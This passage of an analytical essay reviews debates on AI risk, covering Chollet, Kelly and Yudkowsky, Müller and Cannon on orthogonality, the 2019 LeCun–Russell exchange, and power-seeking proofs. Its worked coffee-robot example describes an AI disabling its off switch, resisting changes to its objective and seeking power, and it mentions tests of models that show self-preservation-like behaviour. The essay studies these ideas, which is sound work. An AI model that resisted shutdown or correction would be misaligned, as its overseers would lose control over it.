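Cegłowski doubted that intelligence brings much power over others, and a machine that can't get its way is not very dangerous, however strange its goals. He gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier. He also cited the Australian soldiers who set out in the 1930s to massacre emus with machine guns on trucks, and failed because the emus scattered.

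Gray answered that people are much easier to influence through words than cats are, since you can persuade, hire or blackmail a person. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone online to put it there. He also argued that the more intelligent side learns from repeated encounters, as people did when they went from chasing rats with clubs to using poison and birth control. This explains how a machine without a body could act in the world, but not whether it would win against people who knew what it was doing and were trying to stop it.

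Chollet's version of the objection was that if brains determined how well people solve problems, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences among people tell us little about what other designs could do. He argued that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't build one. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

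AlphaGo Zero shows that machines can surpass the best human performance. It is weaker evidence that a machine could gain power, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practice it as many times as needed. A machine trying to seize control of a country could not practice this way.

### How fast a machine could improve itself

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that this could not happen because intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a few thousand words and never learned to read. Improving the brain alone, he wrote, is like speeding up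 the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more output, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. He thought science already improves itself, yet progresses only linearly.

Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience, but answered that acquiring it might take three days instead of three decades. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times faster, which allows for a large bottleneck and is still very fast. He broadly agreed that science had recently progressed at a steady rate, but blamed human bureaucracies for this. He cited the world economy as a counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially.

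Kelly also objected to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Cegłowski added that surgeons can't become better at surgery by operating on the part of their own brain that is good at it. Gray replied that a program can do something very similar by installing a faster algorithm in itself or in a copy.

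Yudkowsky had argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a machine improves when it uses its gains to improve itself further. Suppose the first round of work makes an AI 10 percent better at AI research, the second adds 5 percent and the third 2.5 percent. If the gains keep halving, the AI will level off at about 20 percent better. If every round instead makes it 10 percent better than before, it will be more than 100 times better after 50 rounds. Those 50 rounds could take a month or a century, depending on how long the experiments take. As of 2017, neither side had measured the returns or how long the rounds would take.

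These arguments are about speed, so they matter to Bostrom's version of the danger, in which the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead, and to the hard takeoff in Goertzel's list. But Chollet wrote that civilization as a whole "will create superhuman AI", perhaps over centuries. A machine that took two hundred years to build could still have a bad goal and a reason to resist correction, though people would have longer to notice and fix the problem.

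Kelly conceded more than either of the others. He ended by saying that he might be wrong, that superhuman AI was a remote but possible threat to humanity's existence, and that engineers should build friendly AI. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, which he thought deserved some work but shouldn't guide all our plans.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Cegłowski had complained that "general intelligence" is slippery, since it can mean anything from human-like reasoning to proficiency with language. Gray took him to be accusing advocates of changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument, and said he knew of no case in which Bostrom had done so. Four years later, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claimed to have found one. They set out the standard argument like this:

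- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: The orthogonality thesis holds, so a machine of any intelligence could have any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI therefore puts humanity's survival at risk.

Bostrom defines superintelligence broadly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon called this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end, which they called instrumental intelligence. Other researchers also define intelligence instrumentally. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared more than 70 definitions and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Russell calls something intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve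 what it wants, given what it has perceived. Müller and Cannon thought each premise was true in its own sense of "intelligence". But an argument is invalid if a word changes meaning between its premises, so they asked whether both premises could be true under one meaning.

Müller and Cannon first took "intelligence" to mean general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and change them. A machine that exceeded people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon saw no reason to think it could keep just any goal. They then took "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs are already far better than people at finding winning moves, but they threaten nobody, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it starts to think about its power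 supply. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can think about its power supply wouldn't also reflect on its goal.

They used an imaginary Go program to argue that advocates draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts an AI could have and those it couldn't. Advocates expect the program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently expect it never to realize that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

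Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and he went through the possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised. A machine would have to be able to reflect on its goals to be superintelligent. If it revised a goal, it would act on the new one, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect is an open question, but it would rarely revise its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

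Häggström also found two meanings in the claim that a thought is "accessible" to the machine. It could mean that the machine can consider the thought, or that it can conclude the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a person can, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He argued that "killing all humans has negative utility" is likewise false for a machine whose utility counts only wins at Go.

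That reply depends on measuring utility by the machine's own goal, which Müller and Cannon would not accept. Häggström's next step is stronger. He restated the thought as the claim that killing everyone would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The machine could easily work out that this is true, but it would have no reason to care. Suppose it ranks plans by the chance of winning, and its best moves give it a 60 percent chance. Once it can think about the world beyond the board, it finds that a bribe would raise that to 95 percent. It may also understand that bribery is dishonorable, but this does not change the bribe's chance of success. Thinking beyond the board gives the machine more plans to choose from without changing how it ranks them.

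Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis when they wrote that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom allowed for a machine that knows every truth of ethics and still goes on computing pi. The charge of invalidity also fails, because a wide enough skill at reaching goals is both general and instrumental, as Legg and Hutter's definition shows. Müller and Cannon's question about real machines is harder to dismiss, because Häggström's answer assumes that the machine keeps a fixed ranking separate from everything else it learns, and nobody had shown that a system with such broad understanding would be built that way. Häggström also conceded that the machine might give up its goal if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

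The argument also lacks a premise about instrumental convergence, which Bostrom relied on to predict danger because the orthogonality thesis doesn't predict it by itself. Müller and Cannon discussed convergence but did not make it a premise, so the argument they tested was weaker than his. They also accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Many advocates would say this was the problem they had been describing.

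### Chollet's tests and the progress of 2025–2026

Chollet later designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems instead of repeating memorized skills. In a January 2025 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that passing the first version shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little information about how close a system is to human intelligence. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thought the field had reached the limits of simply making models larger and was moving toward systems that adapt to new problems on their own.

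Lightcone's podcast *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 2026) covered his launch of a third version of the test, in which agents have to explore strange environments and work out the goal without instructions. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software connecting it to the test, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. That 37-point gain from changing the surrounding software supports Chollet's 2017 argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings as well as the brain. But engineers could make the change quickly, which weakens the idea that surroundings will hold machines back for long.

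Chollet, who wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, is now trying to build it. His position has changed less than this suggests, because he now uses the term to mean the ability to learn efficiently in new situations. That ability doesn't require a mind that is good at every possible problem, and using the term this way doesn't commit him to believing in an intelligence explosion.

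Kelly's forecast has held up worse. He expected no AI to be general purpose, and it is hard to describe Astra as a specialist. His point that abilities come in different mixtures is still useful, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, develops its implications. Even the most capable systems should sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. Those failures don't by themselves show a lack of great general intelligence, and an excellent score on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability. Cegłowski's complaint about definitions also still applies. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", neither defined the term.

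In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* was still recommending Cegłowski's talk, including his remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". He had qualified this with "given our current technology", but the technology has changed, and researchers now run experiments on whether AI systems lie or resist shutdown. He had also said that nobody could improve a trained network by tweaking it, only by retraining it on more data. But an AI can speed up AI research without modifying its own network, by writing code and running experiments for the people training its successor.

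Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that models were beginning to automate research and make original discoveries. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the enormous computing centers, so full self-improvement had not arrived. Chollet had described bottlenecks of this kind, though AI companies are working to remove some of them. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The day before, Naam (2026) had given the skeptical view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030, but agreed with skeptics that today's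 models still lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive at real jobs as a result.

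## LeCun, Zador and Russell on whether ordinary goals lead to seeking power, 2016–2019

Cegłowski, Kelly and Chollet disputed claims about what a superintelligent machine could be. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was willing to suppose that people would build one, but saw no reason it would care about its own survival or want to take over. Stuart Russell thought LeCun had overlooked a simple piece of mathematics. They made these points in the press for several years and argued with each other directly in the autumn of 2019.

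### No instinct for survival

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He added that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing resources the narrow AI would win, because the general AI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

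In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) gave LeCun the same answer he had given Pinker, that the worry was about instrumental goals rather than malevolence. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away. He did not respond to the comparison with a car without brakes, although it applied to his own argument. He also ignored LeCun's proposal for a narrow AI, because LeCun had put his post between tags marking it as not really serious. But LeCun proposed the narrow AI again in a Quora session and in the 2019 debate, so he was more attached to the idea than his tags indicated.

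In the Quora session, LeCun said that the will to dominate is human, "and only for certain humans", as City AM reported in *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He also said that we would have to be very stupid to let AI become a threat to our existence, and disagreed with those who claimed we would have to be very smart to prevent it. Advocates mostly replied to the first remark, about what machines will want, rather than the second, about how hard it is to build them safely.

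NYU's (2016) program for a conference on the ethics of AI lists talks by LeCun and Bostrom in the same session on October 14. In *When the Singularity Comes, Will A.I. Fear Death?*, Brown reported that LeCun told a New York University audience that an agent's drives and moral fiber are "orthogonal to intelligence". Bostrom uses the same word for nearly the same thesis, but LeCun took it to mean that a machine would not care about being switched off. Brown also quoted Stuart Armstrong, who gave the advocates' usual answer with the example of a thermostat that prefers to stay on so that it can keep a home at the perfect temperature.

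Armstrong's thermostat feels no fear, but the economist James Miller told Brown that for almost any goal an AI could have, "its fear of death will cause the A.I. to kill us". Miller's explanation was also instrumental, since he was thinking of a machine that needs the energy people use. Anyone who took "fear of death" literally would have had good reason to side with LeCun.

LeCun told the BBC that nobody would build human drives such as hunger or self-preservation into robots. Russell replied in Vanity Fair that it was "simply and mathematically false" that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. A machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it's dead, he said, and it will kill you if you threaten it on the way. He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a transcript of the later debate, reproduces Russell's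 reply.

LeCun had denied that machines would have an instinct to survive, and Russell replied that they would have a reason to, so both could have been right. But Russell went too far in saying that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to survive. A machine whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to survive, and even the coffee robot would kill someone only if that gave it the best chance of delivering the coffee.

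In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* (2017), an interviewer asked LeCun about a hypothetical hedge fund program that maximizes its returns by buying food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society already has laws and other checks to stop companies that only maximize profit from wrecking the economy, and that AI would have them too. He did not 

repeat his claim that machines lack greed. He added that learning to build safe systems would take time, as it had with airplanes. This answered the advocates' argument much better than his earlier remarks about instincts.

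### The debate of 2019

On September 26, 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's website. They argued from evolution, much as Pinker did, that intelligence helps animals survive, as horns do, but that neither creates a drive to dominate. AI, they added, never had to evolve a survival instinct. They pointed out that male elephants often fight for dominance while females live in cooperative groups, and suggested that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

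LeCun and Zador gave HAL 9000, a computer that turns on its crew to preserve itself, as an example of the trope they were rejecting. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun* that year, LeCun called HAL a case of "value misalignment", in which a machine with an objective, and no constraint such as not killing people, will do damaging things to achieve it. That is Russell's argument, and the essay leaves it out. The essay also cites Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being as a sign that people can choose a machine's goals, but LeCun said on the podcast that he thought Asimov's laws were impractical.

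LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Elliot Olds commented that LeCun had never addressed the real worry. His example was an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist being shut down because it would then make less. Russell added his coffee robot, described as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a fixed set of situations, actions and rewards. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, and that nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

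Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
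3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine did something they had not foreseen.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it physically, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing resources.

LeCun also wrote that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair for not understanding instrumental convergence. He said he did understand it, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He accepted that a coffee-fetching robot without safeguards would resist being switched off, but denied that anyone would build one. Russell was therefore wrong to assume that LeCun still needed the argument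 explained.

Zador objected to the button, asking who had decided that switching off the person was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If the robot were so powerful that it had nothing to fear, it could choose from infinitely many other plans, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that the plan was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

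Zador was right that killing people is often a risky way to protect a cup of coffee. But the force field example supports most of Russell's argument, because a robot that hides behind a force field is resisting its owners without hating anybody. Russell made this harder to see by choosing an example in which the robot kills someone.

### How large a penalty

Nobody in the thread put numbers on the safeguards, but a small example shows what they can do. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.05 chance at each step that someone switches it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. It could instead spend one step disabling the switch, at the same risk, and then finish the task with no risk of being switched off. That plan is worth 0.95 however long the task is. For a two-step task, leaving the switch alone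 is worth 0.9025, so the robot disables it.

Now add a safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind, a penalty of 0.1 if the robot disables the switch. That plan is then worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and the robot leaves the switch alone. But the same penalty fails when the task is longer:

| Steps in the task | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, no penalty | Disable it, penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
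| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.950 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.950 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.950 | 0.855 |

Russell is right that the robot needs no survival instinct to resist, because the values in the third column depend only on the value of coffee and the risk of being switched off. But his phrase "however small" holds only if disabling the switch has no downside. If the extra step cooled the coffee and reduced its value by 6 percent, disabling the switch would be worth 0.893, and on a two-step task the robot would leave the switch alone.

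LeCun is right that one simple term can reverse the robot's choice. If the robot has only one cup to deliver, a penalty of 1 would work however long the task takes, because the robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch. His first answer is also correct, since the robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. But this helps less with a robot that has an ongoing job. If the robot would deliver a cup at every step for 100 steps, it can expect about 19 cups if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables the switch first. The penalty would have to exceed 80 cups.

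Designers could make the penalty so large that the length of the job wouldn't matter, but accidents would then be a problem. If the penalty is 1,000 cups and the robot thinks there is a 1-in-500 chance of accidentally knocking out the switch on its way to the kitchen, it will refuse to fetch the coffee. Designers would also have to define what they are penalizing. A robot that locks the kitchen door to keep people away from the switch has not disabled it, so it still gets the full 0.95.

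LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. In a machine that plans like the coffee robot, an instrumental goal is as strong as the loss it prevents. For example, disabling the switch gains the robot about 0.05 on a two-step task and 0.35 on a ten-step task. Solitary animals may likewise have little to gain from dominating others.

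### Whether anyone can write the safeguards

After LeCun's five answers, hardly anyone in the thread argued about survival instincts. LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot capable of killing people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. She thought aligning a machine's values with ours was still a research problem, but that researchers would solve it as part of building such machines. Richard Mallah answered that an objective would need too many caveats to add one by one, and that companies would want to make money from AI before they had got it right.

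Russell wrote that people were already building machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", and gave social media as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this confirmed his point, because Facebook's engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the engineers had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

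They drew opposite lessons from the same facts, and both lessons are sound but limited. Facebook's history shows that very capable engineers do choose bad objectives for powerful systems, which LeCun had said would take unbelievable stupidity. It also shows that they could correct a bad objective. But the software had no way to stop them, so its history isn't evidence of whether people could correct a machine that planned ways to avoid correction.

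LeCun thought people had long experience with this kind of problem. They correct children by teaching them and adults by passing laws, and they even manage to correct corporations and governments, which he called superhuman. He expected machines to be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly. He admitted that correcting corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a more immediate threat to humanity's existence than AI. That does not fit well with his later remark in the thread that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that remark with the example of climate change. He said nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity, yet in pursuing profit they had outwitted everyone else for decades.

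Toward the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. They should also have an easy way to train small parts of the objective through ordinary interaction. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

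This could happen for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refuses to take up checkers. If the coffee robot's owner wants to make it fetch tea instead, the robot has the same reason to block the change as to protect its off switch, because either would stop it from fetching coffee. LeCun's third answer therefore works only if the machine lets people use the update mechanism. Bengio came closest to saying this when he suggested that future systems might foil our attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that we could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. Bengio doubted that this would be easy because, in existing methods where one network judges another's output, the judge tends to be biased, and a system trained against a fixed judge goes wrong.

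The coffee robot also shows why Russell's own proposal, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, might work better than a penalty. Suppose the robot believes that people reach for the switch only when the coffee would do harm, perhaps because a guest is allergic, and that such a cup is worth −5. On a two-step task, disabling the switch adds a 0.0475 chance of delivering the coffee, but only in cases where someone wanted to stop it. Disabling the switch therefore lowers the plan's value from 0.9025 to 0.9025 − (5 × 0.0475) = 0.665, so the robot leaves it alone, and would do the same on a longer task. But this depends on the robot trusting the people around it. If it decided that they usually press the switch by mistake, it would value those extra deliveries again.

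Bengio summarized the thread fairly. He wrote that the argument came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He thought it reasonable to expect that they could in the future, but was not sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, though LeCun had never given a number, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. If he was right, part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, which no fact about machines could settle. Bengio also worried that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones.

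LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained them in advance, after which they did their task without referring to any objective. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with this line and described the debate as one about whether AI will "rise up and murder us all", although by then Russell and LeCun were mostly discussing how to correct objectives.

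The objection was reasonable in 2019 but did not remain so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) described systems in which a user states an objective, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it along the way. Researchers have since seen behavior that looks like self-preservation in tests of current models, although Futurism's *Drive to Survive* suggested the models were probably following patterns in their training data.

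### Proofs about most goals

Russell's example covers one robot with one goal. Other researchers tried to prove that a machine would seek resources or avoid shutdown for a wide range of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagined a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in every region and adds up the value it assigns to each region's final state. Resources let it take more actions. Suppose the agent cares only about one region, and people live in another. Stripping the people's region never makes the agent worse off if this yields at least as many resources as it uses, and makes it better off if the resources gained allow a better plan for the region it cares about.

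Benson-Tilsen and Soares listed Pinker and Pagel among those who saw no reason to expect AI to work against us. The agent in their model trades with people only as long as it gains more from trade than from taking what it wants. It leaves people alone only if it values the region where they live, and even then they might not be safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that their theorems would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. LeCun could have accepted all of this and replied that engineers would make sure the agent cared about people.

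Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more general result in 2021, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. As Thorstad presents it, they defined the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In symbols,

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best plan starting from position *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being at *s* now, and E is the average over possible rewards. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

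For example, suppose that a patient robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to two corners, and that it can stay in either corner forever. The hallway has no reward. The off state and the two corners have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible orders. Being off is best in two of them, so the robot stays on in the other four. By the formula, the off state has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. The hallway has a power of 8/3, because the robot can pick the better corner. With 99 corners instead of two, the robot would switch itself off in only one case out of 100.

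Turner and colleagues proved two theorems of this kind. Both compare two positions, A and B, where the agent's possible futures from A include a copy of everything it could do from B, perhaps with different places in the same roles. The first theorem is that A gives the agent at least as much power as B for most rewards. The second is that moving to A is at least as likely to be optimal as moving to B for most rewards, as long as the agent can't reach either set of futures another way. "Most" here means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to places, as in the six orders above. An agent that is off can only stay off, so most rewards favor staying on.

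The theorems assume a finite number of situations, rewards that depend only on the present situation, and an agent that finds the best possible plan. The model doesn't include training. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports a prediction of catastrophe. He points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that some things, such as money, would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, advocates need the still stronger claim that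 many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems show at most that agents will tend to avoid being shut down, which would make a machine harder to stop if it tried to rule us but doesn't show that it would try.

His second objection concerns how the theorems represent shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a huge, inescapable network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the second theorem most rewards then favor going there. Either this works on real machines, and designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or it fails because any sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to what machines will do, and the prediction about shutdown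 also loses its support.

Thorstad also questions whether reassigning rewards shows anything about a real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding these options greatly increases the number of swaps that favor a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. A machine that learns its values from reasonably good training is in a similar position. Belrose and Pope made much the same complaint about random goals.

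These objections are strong against Turner's theorems but much weaker against Russell's example. Russell chose one ordinary goal and calculated what follows from it, instead of counting goals. His robot will not go to Dreamland because there is no coffee there. The objection about the bank does apply to Russell, since a robot that also cares about people may let them switch it off. But that objection depends on LeCun's claim that engineers will give the robot such values, which neither the theorems nor Thorstad's examples can confirm.

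The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found only biases toward particular choices, where advocates had expected something closer to guarantees. The biases favor keeping one's present desires and making choices that leave more choices for later, which gives some support to two of the goals on Bostrom's list. But as Thorstad explains, Gallow doubts that these biases lead to conquest, because disempowering people could leave a machine with fewer agents to interact with and therefore fewer options.

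### Two kinds of power

Tarsney defended part of the advocates' claim in 2025. He imagined an agent whose goals we know nothing about, except that it prefers some outcomes to others, and treated its options as lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a machine that is on can usually do nothing and get the only lottery available to a machine that is off, which is whatever happens without it.

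Gallow had warned that a claim like this is uninteresting if power simply means being able to get what you want. Tarsney replied that his results also show that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. But he admitted that real choices seldom fit the pattern, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

Tarsney also proved that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome for certain rather than five sixths of the time. But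 an agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second, because it can get that outcome half the time rather than a third of the time.

The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents that maximize expected utility would find this tempting unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a great deal by trying. The prediction is much weaker in a world with many strong rivals, like the present one. This partly supports LeCun's answers about physical attack and defensive machines, since both describe ways to make an agent lose more by seeking power. But they help only while the defenses can match the machine, and if they can't, Tarsney's result favors Russell.

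Tarsney's paper treats safeguards as an aversion to seeking power. If a machine could have such an aversion, nobody can be certain that it will seek power in any given situation. Tarsney thought that when we know nothing about a machine's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. LeCun would object that engineers know something about the goals they choose. Tarsney's argument is compatible with this objection, since he did not claim that real machines will have anything like random goals or that aligning them will be hard.

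He also distinguished having power from taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and none will give way.

Two papers from 2026 return to the question of being switched off. *The Veto Variable* argues that stopping early sets back any goal that takes time, so explaining why a machine would count shutdown as a loss doesn't require a claim about most goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites Gallow, Nate Sharadin, and Southan and colleagues as critics of the standard argument. It replies to that argument that an agent usually has a set of goals, and staying on may help with one of them without helping with the set. For example, a robot that wants to deliver coffee, and also wants to stop when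 its owner tells it to, has reasons both to protect its off switch and to leave it alone.

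## What language models show about where goals come from

The robot in Russell's example pursues coffee because Russell wrote down a reward for coffee. In the 2010s, most people on both sides expected a designer to write an AI's goal this way, and they argued about whether it would be a good one. Hibbard and Goertzel came closer to what happened, since Hibbard wanted machines to learn from labeled examples and Goertzel wanted to raise one like a child. Nobody writes down a language model's goals. The ways it tends to behave come from training, and researchers can now change the training and see how the behavior changes.

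### From predicting text to completing tasks

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word the author actually wrote. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. If the passage is "she poured him a cup of tea" and the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7.

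Predicting the next word well across trillions of words takes more than grammar. A network can continue a landlord's threatening letter better if it captures how angry landlords write, and the same is true for saints, swindlers and the robots of science fiction. After this training alone, it can imitate any of them but has no particular tendency to be helpful. *Desired behaviors*, a paper on the ethics of machine learning, quotes Long Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

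Developers try to close the gap with further training. They train the model on sample conversations with a helpful assistant. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a separate network to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the model toward answers that this network scores highly. Then they have the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as fixing software bugs, and reinforce whatever it did in the attempts that passed. A model can therefore pick up the habits of characters in its training text, a tendency to please its raters, and tricks for getting a task marked as complete.

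Bostrom's 2012 paper allowed for part of this. He thought people could predict a superintelligence's motives from its designers' intentions, from the instrumental reasons that almost any goal provides, or from motives inherited from a human. His example of inheritance was a detailed copy of one person's brain, and he warned that the copying could corrupt the person's values. A language model instead inherits from the writings of millions of people, which include stories with invented villains.

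Bostrom had also expected simple goals to be easier to build than humanlike values. But developers built language models that imitated human values fairly well before anyone knew how to give a network one simple goal and be sure it had no others. Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much that imitation mattered.

### Insecure code and talk of ruling humans

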